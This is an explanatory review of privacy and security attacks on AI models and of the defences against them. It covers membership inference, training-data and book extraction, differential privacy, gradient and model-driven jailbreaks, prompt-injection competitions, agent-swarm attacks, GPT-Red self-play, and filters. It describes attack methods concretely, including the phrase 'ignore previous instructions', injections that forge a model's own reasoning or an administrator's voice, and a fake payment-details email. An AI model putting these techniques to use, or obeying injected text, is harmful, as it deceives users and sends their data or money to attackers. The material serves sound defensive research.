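Hiding a model's reasoning has also proved difficult. Claude returns a coded reference instead of its full reasoning, and the customer's software sends the reference back to continue the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign, first seen in July 2026, that also got models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking any encryption. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals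 ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

There is little public evidence about which countermeasures work. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted language models and found that researchers tested defences on production services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

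### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

The attack works because models usually do better on examples they have trained on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2017), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, learned to recognise the difference using "shadow models":

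1. Collect or synthesise data similar to the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models, each on a different part of it, and record which examples went into each.
3. Query the shadow models with examples from inside and outside their training sets, and label each answer "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
5. Query the target model with the record in question, and give its answer to that classifier.

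Overfitting makes it much easier to tell whether a record was in a model's training data. One model, trained by Google's service to sort shoppers into 100 groups, classified nearly all its training records correctly but only about 66% of new ones. About 94% of the records that the attack identified as training data were correctly identified, compared with 50% for guessing. When the shoppers were sorted into two groups, the model classified about 98% of new records correctly, and the attack was barely better than guessing.

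High confidence alone is a poor test of whether a record was in the training data, because models predict some records confidently even without training on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore compared the target model's loss on a record with the losses of models trained with and without that record. If the loss is typically 0.1 for models trained with the record and 1.5 for models trained without it, a loss of 0.2 strongly suggests membership. If the loss is about 0.01 for both groups, the attacker can't use it to tell whether the record was in the training data.

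They also argued that average accuracy is the wrong measure. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people were in the training data, and an attack flags 70% of members and 30% of everyone else. It flags 70 members and 2,970 others, so any one person it flags was almost certainly not in the data. An attack that flags only five people, all of them members, is a more serious breach of privacy, even though it is a worse classifier.

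### Do membership tests work on language models?

Researchers have disputed whether querying a language model can reveal if it was trained on a given passage, and much of the disagreement arose from a flaw in the benchmarks. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) scored a passage by its least likely words, assuming that a passage from the training data would contain fewer words the model rated very unlikely. The method seemed to work reasonably well when tested on Wikipedia articles about events before and after the models' training data ended.

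But old and new articles differ in many ways, most obviously in the dates they mention. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, drew members and non-members from the same collection instead, and in most settings the existing attacks barely beat guessing. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, beat the published attacks on several benchmarks with simple tests that did not use the model, so success on those benchmarks was not evidence that an attack had detected membership.

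That left open whether the attacks were weak or the signal was missing. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters, which let them run the much stronger comparison of losses. The attack worked, but only modestly. In realistic settings, it ranked a random member above a random non-member less than 70% of the time, and many verdicts on individual texts were so unstable that they were no better than a coin flip. Training reference models comparable to a leading chatbot would also be extremely expensive for outsiders.

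There is a signal, but it is too weak to prove much about a typical document that a large model trained on once. An author who wants proof could plan ahead by picking one of 1,000 random strings, hiding it in a web page, and later checking which of the 1,000 a model assigns the highest probability. If the model never trained on the page, the hidden string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

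### Reconstructing faces and text

In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like, whereas membership inference starts from a record the attacker already has. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) attacked a face recognition model by searching for the image to which the model assigned the highest confidence for one person's name. This produced a recognisable face.

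Their black-box attack took about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for all 40 people in the model. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a close copy of the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the search on the copy and recovered all 40 faces with about a twentieth of the queries. Stealing a model can therefore make it easier to expose its training data.

The reconstructed face is an image that is typical of the label according to the model, not a copy of any training photograph. It reveals a person's appearance only because each label in a face recognition model stands for one person. A label such as "dog" covers many animals, so the same search would not reveal what any particular dog looks like.

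Language models can reproduce text from their training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability, for instance compared with a smaller model. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 were copied from the training data, and some contained people's names and contact details.

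Training a model to behave as a chatbot hides memorized training data but doesn't remove it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes stopped after a while and produced training data. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries.

More recent work has recovered whole books. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, found that most books left little trace in most models, but that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, then tried four commercial models, giving each the opening of a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. These are the results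 for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Needed a jailbreak? | Share of the book recovered nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

An attacker can recover a whole novel from a model but can't tell whether a typical web page was in its training data. The main reason is probably repetition. Memorisation rises steeply with the number of times a text appears in the training data, and popular novels appear all over the web, in full or in quotations. Personal details that appear on only one obscure page are therefore less likely to be extracted, but it can happen, as a few of the passages recovered from GPT-2 came from a single document.

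### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does give a guarantee. It requires that training would have turned out almost the same way without any one record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

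A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. Suppose δ = 0 and an attacker starts out thinking a person is equally likely to be in the data or not. The trained model can't shift those odds by more than a factor of e^ε, so the attacker's confidence can't exceed e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
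| 8 | 99.97% |

Researchers often report results at ε = 8, where the formal guarantee of differential privacy allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a record was in the training data. Attacks usually fall far short of this limit, so such a model may still be fairly private, but the evidence for that comes from testing rather than from the proof.

*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2019) illustrates the idea with a picture in which each bit has a 25% chance of flipping. No single bit is reliable, but the picture is still recognisable. The same method works for a survey. If 30% of people have some condition and each yes-or-no answer has a 25% chance of flipping, about 40% of the recorded answers will be "yes" (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25). The researcher knows the flipping rate and can work back to 30%. But a recorded "yes" is only three times as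 likely from someone with the condition as from someone without it, which makes ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

### Private training and PATE

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the usual way to train a neural network privately. It changes ordinary training in two ways. At each step, the developer computes a separate gradient for every example and shrinks any longer than a limit C. The developer then averages the gradients and adds random Gaussian noise in proportion to C before updating the parameters.

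With C = 1 and a batch of 1,000 examples, no record, however unusual, can move the average by more than 0.001, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so ε grows.

PATE, short for "private aggregation of teacher ensembles", puts the noise somewhere else. Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2016. It has four steps:

1. Divide the sensitive data into separate parts, and train a "teacher" model on each.
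2. Show the teachers an unlabelled example from public data, and count their votes for each label.
3. Add random noise to each count, and take the label with the highest total.
4. Train a "student" model on the public examples with these labels, and release only the student.

Each record can affect only one teacher and therefore one vote. The voting defence against poisoning relies on the same fact. Suppose 230 of 250 teachers vote "7" and 20 vote "1", and the noise typically shifts each count by about 20. The answer will almost always be "7", whatever any one teacher does, so it reveals almost nothing about any record. If the vote is 126 to 124, one record could decide which label leads, so answering causes a greater loss of privacy.

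The teachers respond to only a limited number of queries, all before the student is released. After that, attackers can query the student as much as they like, or even read its parameters, without weakening the guarantee. On handwritten digits, the student reached 98.0% accuracy with ε = 2.04, compared with 99.2% without privacy. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 90.7% with ε = 8.19, compared with 92.8%.

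These losses are small, but the tasks suited the method. PATE needs public data that resembles the private data, and enough private data to train hundreds of teacher models. It also needs questions with a short list of possible answers, because the teachers vote on each answer, and voting on a digit is much easier than voting on a paragraph.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no outside data. The ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues used for comparison in 2017 reached 95.2%. Starting from a model pretrained on a huge image collection narrows the gap considerably. On ImageNet, this gave 86.7% at the same ε, about four points below the best non-private result of the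 time. But the privacy guarantee then covers only the ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't protect anyone in the pretraining collection.

Google's VaultGemma (2025) gives a sense of how much performance language models lose when trained with differential privacy. Google trained this 1-billion-parameter model privately from the start, with ε = 2, and it performed about as well as non-private models of similar size from roughly five years earlier. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of passages from its training data.

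VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Someone whose phone number appears in one sequence gets the full protection, but if it appears in 50, the combined limit rises 50-fold to ε = 100, which is too weak to guarantee any useful protection. Developers can reduce this problem by removing duplicates before training, but they would have to recognise the same phone number in 50 different pages. Differential privacy also does not stop a competitor from copying the model, because it limits only what the answers reveal about individual records.

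## Do the attacks and lessons carry over to language models?

The lessons about testing carry over to language models almost unchanged. As with images, a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks usually fails once the attacker adapts to it. The main attack method doesn't carry over. Following the gradient works far less well on text than on images, and the most effective attackers of language models are now people and other language models.

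### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet only after using a jailbreak, an attack in which the user writes input that gets a language model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read.

The harm usually differs too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that jailbreaks mostly aim at content that could harm the public, while injections harm a particular user, for example by sending out private data or deleting files. A developer can close a jailbreaker's account, but the author of a malicious web page may not have one. (Some researchers also use "direct prompt injection" for a user's own attempt to override the developer's instructions.)

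Injection is possible because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the agent's tool outputs, with special markers between them. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, stress that only these markers separate the parts.

A spreadsheet can store a cell as text so that it never runs as a formula, but a language model has no equivalent setting to stop it from following instructions in the text it reads. Training can teach the model to ignore requests in a stranger's email, but this is a learned tendency, like a classifier's tendency to label cats correctly, and an attacker can look for inputs where it fails.

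### How text differs from images

An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255, but changing text means replacing one token with another. The attacker therefore can't build up a large effect in text from many tiny steps.

Text also has no agreed perturbation budget, or limit on how much an attacker may change an input. Researchers could compare image defences because nearly all tests allowed the same changes, such as up to 8/255 per colour value. An injected email can be any length and say almost anything, because there is no original for it to resemble. Without a budget, defences such as randomized smoothing have no range of changes to certify against.

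The attacker may need to hide the effect of the attack from users, who often read only the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most attacks counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

The attacker's goal is also more open-ended. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. When a researcher reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, according to SecurityWeek. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, which introduces errors. In one test by Hofer and colleagues, only 52.3% of the attacks the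 judge rated successful had worked.

Success is easier to measure with agents, since a program can check whether the agent sent the email. Most of the evidence below comes from tests of this kind.

### Searching text with gradients

Researchers first tried to adapt the attacks that had worked on images. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for a string of tokens that, added to the end of a harmful request, would make a model answer it. They didn't specify the whole answer. They aimed only for an opening that agreed to help, because a model that has begun to agree usually continues. The loss was

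−log P(agreeing opening | request + added tokens).

If the model gives that opening a probability of 0.1%, the loss is about 6.9, and at 50% it is about 0.7. The search lowers it in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient at each added token. This gives a rough prediction of how much each possible replacement would lower the loss.
2. Choose a random sample from the most promising replacements and run the model on each to find the true loss.
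3. Keep the best one and repeat.

The second step is necessary because a gradient is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. With 20 added tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are a million possible swaps at each step. The gradient reduces these to a shortlist, but the attack is still slow. Nasr and colleagues describe a typical run as 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to find 20 tokens. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' strongest single run against the digit network took 100 gradient steps.

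To make the string work more widely, Zou and colleagues optimised it for many requests and several small open models at once. The attack produced 99 of 100 harmful behaviours on Vicuna, an open chatbot. Strings optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the OpenAI models were so vulnerable.

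These results suggested that language models, like image classifiers, have adversarial examples that attackers can find using gradients and that transfer between models. Zou and colleagues noted that developers almost never used the defences that worked on images, because of their drawbacks and narrow scope, and thought language models might face a similar contest between attackers and defenders.

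### Why gradients lost their lead

The analogy has held up poorly for agents. Hofer and colleagues compared the gradient method with TAP, which uses one language model to write candidate injections and a second to score the target's responses, then continues the search from the best candidates. They tested 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo, which simulates offices, banks, travel services and messaging systems.

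| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B, a small open model | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 24.1% | Under 1% (transferred from an open model) |
| Search by a language model | 45.2% | 4.7% |

Using the gradient did not seem to help. When Hofer and colleagues chose replacement tokens at random and kept the rest of the method the same, the success rate on two of the simulated settings was about 33%, compared with about 25% with the gradient.

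Transfer was also weak. Strings optimised on the small Qwen model worked 24% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By contrast, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's altered pictures did transfer to commercial models. The low success rates don't prove that large models resist gradient attacks, because nobody outside OpenAI can compute GPT-5's gradients. Optimising the strings on several models instead of one might also have improved transfer, as it did for Zou and colleagues.

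A language model used to search for attacks can change the meaning of a whole message at once, which is an advantage over other search methods. The best approach depended on the target. Text that claimed special authority often worked on Qwen at the first attempt but rarely worked on GPT-5. The injections that worked on GPT-5 made the attacker's action look like a normal part of the user's task. A filter for commanding language would probably miss them.

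The attacking model's ability matters too. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 as the attacker, the success rate of injections meant to work across many tasks rose from 10.7% to 45.2% against Qwen, and from 0.4% to 4.7% against GPT-5. Some attacking models refused the task, and some wrote an injection that warned the target not to trust it.

Reinforcement learning also changes the attacking model's parameters. The model proposes an injection or jailbreak, receives a score for how well the attack worked, and becomes more likely to produce similar text if the score was high. The score needs careful design. In one of Nasr and colleagues' runs, the attacking model learned to repeat the target phrase over and over. This raised the score because language models tend to continue repetitions, but it did not test the defence.

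### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published or commercial defences using gradient search, reinforcement learning, search by a language model, and human attackers. They chose the methods they expected to work best against each defence rather than trying all four on every one. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

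| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to set trusted text apart | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 2% | 96% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a dummy task and compares the agent's actions | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to flag injections | 0% | 71% |

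The last two rows are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. Some of the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 had a similar problem.

The MELON defence relies on an injection causing the same action in both the real run and the dummy run. Without a description of the defence, the search still succeeded 76% of the time on another model, Llama 3.3 70B. Once given a description, the attacking model soon found instructions that took effect only in the real run, and success rose to 95%.

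With no defence, GPT-5 mini withstood all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A useless defence tested on this model with only the fixed attacks would therefore have received a perfect score.

GPT-5 mini was still harder to attack than the other models. The search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Its success rate was lowest against Spotlighting, which may have helped somewhat, but the researchers ran the search only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs.

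People did better than the automated search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because it compares one run of the search with everyone who tried a scenario. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search. People also needed fewer attempts. The search had up to 800 queries per scenario, and the most efficient participant needed as few as 50.

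According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers had "overlooked" the lessons of the previous decade and were testing language-model defences less well than image defences had been tested ten years earlier. Adaptive attacks had become the norm in papers on image defences, but papers on language models had gone back to reusing lists of old jailbreaks and injections, or running a standard attack without adjusting it to the defence.

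The charge seems fair, but the difficulty of testing text defences is an excuse. A designer of an image defence could run PGD, the many-step gradient attack, and get a reasonable first estimate of its robustness in minutes. Text has no equally dependable attack, and Nasr and colleagues say their own automated methods are less reliable than PGD. A thorough test therefore needs skilled people, as in the rest of computer security. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs that fix an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because their attacks would have failed against these in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore do not show that every kind of defence fails.

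MetaSecAlign was trained on injections that its designers had prepared in advance. Like the image networks trained on weak attacks, it had little resistance to new injections.

Fixed tests have also misled people about commercial products. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test in which no injection got past an automatic safety check in Claude Code. It reports that a researcher's targeted attack then worked 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

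### A public competition

Dziemian and colleagues collected attacks on a much larger scale. In their competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and about 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants could fill in one piece of text, such as the body of an email, and see the preceding conversation and the exact action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers seldom know this much, but participants had only one message to fool the agent, and most of the models ran with reasoning mode off. The co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were tested, but participants saw only anonymous names for the models.

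More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge were only weakly correlated with resistance to attacks, and the correlation could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Differences in training between companies seem to matter more than capability.

Unlike Hofer and colleagues' strings of tokens, attacks written by people did transfer, but mostly in one direction. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Those that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each other model, but none of those that worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who gets past a resistant model can therefore probably use the same attack on weaker ones, but practising on a weak model may not help much against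 a strong one.

One template, which presented the situation to the model as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Participants may have learned such tricks from one another or from earlier competitions, so this result doesn't show how easily a newcomer could find them.

### Why a 1% success rate can be high

A rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

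1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of success, they all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker who sends one malicious email to each of 1,000 people also makes 1,000 attempts, and may need only one to work. A failed attempt has almost no consequences for the attacker if nobody notices it.

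Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% after ten. Presumably some scenarios were easy to attack and others withstood every attempt. With the safeguards, at least one of 200 attempts still succeeded 57.1% of the time.

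The table therefore overstates the risk when an attacker repeats similar attempts against a target that resists them, and may understate it when the attacker learns from each failure. Developers should report the success rate after many attempts as well as after one, and let the attacker adapt between attempts.

### Swarms of attacking agents

By late 2026, the leading models had become much harder to attack with prompt injections written by people. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of attacks taken from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described it as the company's most robust model on an external benchmark of prompt injections.

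Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved. They created 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted the agent to do something harmless but unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. A model may refuse to steal a password because theft is harmful, but still follow an attacker's other instructions. Harmless goals test whether the model ignores the attacker's instructions even when it has no other reason to refuse them.

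The attack used 16 copies of a language model in eight teams of two. Each copy wrote injections, tested them on the target and got feedback on how close each injection came to succeeding. The copies shared notes and could read the best attempts so far. Each team started with a different strategy, drawn from methods that had worked before. Together, the copies could make up to 320 queries per scenario. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details.

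The researchers switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, so the results measure the models alone. They counted a scenario as resisted if every attempt failed.

| Target | Resisted 150 queries from Gemini 3.8 Flash | Resisted 150 queries from Gemini 4 Argon | Resisted all 320 queries from Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
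| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most resistant model, but it still followed the attacker's instructions in about a third of the scenarios within the full budget. The three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, failed in 99% of them despite doing well on ordinary benchmarks.

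Newer Gemini models were more resistant to attacks, but the newest, Gemini 4 Argon, was also the strongest attacker. It focused on promising approaches sooner than weaker attackers did and was better at making its goal look like a necessary step in the user's task. Across five attacking models, those that scored higher on a separate test of hacking ability also tended to be better attackers, though five models are too few to establish much.

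Learning from earlier attempts also helped the attacker. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked its own model, 13 attacks succeeded within the first 150 queries and another 21 in the next 170, a higher rate. When the attacking agents could also save successful methods from one scenario for use in the next, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 queries in only 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when the agents started each scenario with no methods. The main results therefore probably understate what a persistent attacker could do to these models.

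The attacker's access to information made a smaller difference. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 queries in every scenario when its reasoning was hidden, and in 92% of scenarios when the attacker could read its reasoning.

The failure rates of below 1% on the competition's attacks and 34% here can both be right, because the attacks differed. The competition's attacks were fixed, sought harmful actions and were written by people for older models. The newer attacks were designed for the target, had harmless goals and could continue for hundreds of queries. Kurakin and colleagues changed all these conditions at once, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

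Because the goals were harmless, it is harder to judge from the results how dangerous real attacks would be. Kurakin and colleagues argue that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. That is plausible, but they tested only single steps, and a model might detect the attack before the sequence ends.

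Most attackers would also have less capable tools. The researchers used Gemini without the safety classifiers that might have blocked an ordinary customer from writing attacks. When they used the open-weight models as attackers instead, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 queries in at least 96% of scenarios. This protection may not last long if open models keep improving.

A smaller test left Google's surrounding defences on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios with harmful goals, with 25 queries for each, and succeeded in six. Without those defences, and with harmless goals and up to 150 queries, it had succeeded against the same model in nearly 90% of scenarios. The harmful goals and fewer queries must explain part of the difference, but the defences outside the model may explain much of it.

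## What protects an AI agent that reads untrusted text?

A developer can train the model to ignore planted instructions, filter the text before the model reads it, or limit what the agent can do if an attacker fools it. Limits on actions have worked best against attackers who adapt, but the strictest limits also stop the agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. Training inconveniences users the least and has improved quickly, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore planted instructions.

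### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

SecAlign (2025) trains a model on pairs of answers to an input that contains an injection. One answer does what the user asked and the other obeys the injection, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Fixed attacks then almost never worked. But Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that gradient attacks designed for the defence succeeded 88% of the time on one test and 46% on another. SecAlign's successor, MetaSecAlign, did no better when Nasr and colleagues tested it as one of twelve defences.

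One cause is a shortage of varied attacks to train on. OpenAI's solution was to train a second model to produce new ones. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train against one another. One round works like this:

1. Pick an ordinary agent task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
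2. Pick one place where an outsider could plausibly put text, such as a search result or the body of an email. The attacker may change nothing else.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, see how it responds, and submit a final version.
4. Give the attacker no reward if the final version breaks the rules about what an outsider could control.
5. Insert the final version and let the defender continue its task.
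6. Reward the attacker for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and still completing the user's task. Update both models.

The defender has to complete the task, because otherwise it could resist every attack by refusing everything. The number of defenders also matters. In early runs with only one, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of trick.

Early in training, the attacker told the defender to ignore its previous instructions. Later the attacker wrote text that looked like the defender's private reasoning, and the defender continued from it as if it were its own.

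According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, compared with 13% for people. Part of this gap exists because GPT-Red could test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's special training, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better with the same testing tool. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 by adding false details that made its message seem to come from an administrator.

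### How robust did this make GPT-5.6?

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and tested it in several ways:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red posing as a user who tries to override the developer's rules | 0.05% |
| Injections that people wrote for the 2025 competition | 0% |
| New injections by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts |
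| GPT-Red's strongest injections, and injections in kinds of task left out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

The first figure is the most impressive, but it doesn't cover text from third parties. The last row is the hardest test, because GPT-5.6 had trained only on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks. Some grading errors may have lowered the model's scores, but attacks of a kind it had not trained on still worked fairly often.

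GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could query GPT-5.6 during the "under 4%" test, but an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably do better. Adversarial training for images avoids this problem by generating new attacks against the current network for every batch. OpenAI plans to keep training its models against stronger attackers. Its paper says that earlier versions of GPT-Red had supplied training attacks since GPT-5.2 (its announcement says GPT-5.3), and each release since then has been harder to attack.

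The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI reports that the added robustness came with no loss of ordinary abilities. GPT-Red had less practice with images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so the gains there may be smaller. On a page about its safeguards, OpenAI still calls resistance to injection a "hard, open problem" and describes training as one of several layers of protection.

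### Filters

A filter checks text before the agent reads it, or checks the agent's output. In *AutoDojo*, the PIGuard classifier scored each sentence returned by a tool, and the software deleted the sentences PIGuard flagged. DataFilter uses a language model to remove injected instructions and return the rest of the text.

The attacker in *AutoDojo* sees only how often each injection works. A language model reads the most successful attempts so far, guesses what kind of defence the agent has, and writes a new injection. The software tests that injection on several user requests and adds the result to the list of attempts. After six rounds, the attack success rate against a GPT-4o-mini agent with PIGuard was 28.0%, compared with 0% for a fixed attack.

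In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The fixed injection directly told the AI to send money somewhere else first, and PIGuard deleted nearly all of that text. The adaptive injection was written as part of the bill and said the payment details had changed. It contained no sentence that looked like an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard deleted nothing and the agent paid the attacker. A better classifier might not help much here, because nothing in the text shows which account is correct. Companies also lose money when scammers use the same trick on their accounts departments.

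Adaptive attacks succeed more often when the user specifies less. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user gave the action and all its details, and 31.1% when the agent had to look up a detail such as the payee. It succeeded 54.2% of the time when the user let the text determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The last figure comes from only four user tasks, but other filters showed the same pattern.

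The PIGuard filter also removed text that the agent needed. When there was no attack, the agent completed 43.9% of its tasks with the filter and 66.7% without it.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The simplest limit is to withhold a tool. The software developer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, read untrusted content and communicate with outsiders. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent only two of these three abilities unless a person approves. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to the software-security project OWASP, called both rules helpful but incomplete because some attacks work with only two of the three. Fogel also said that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, since the attacker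 needed only commands already on the list.

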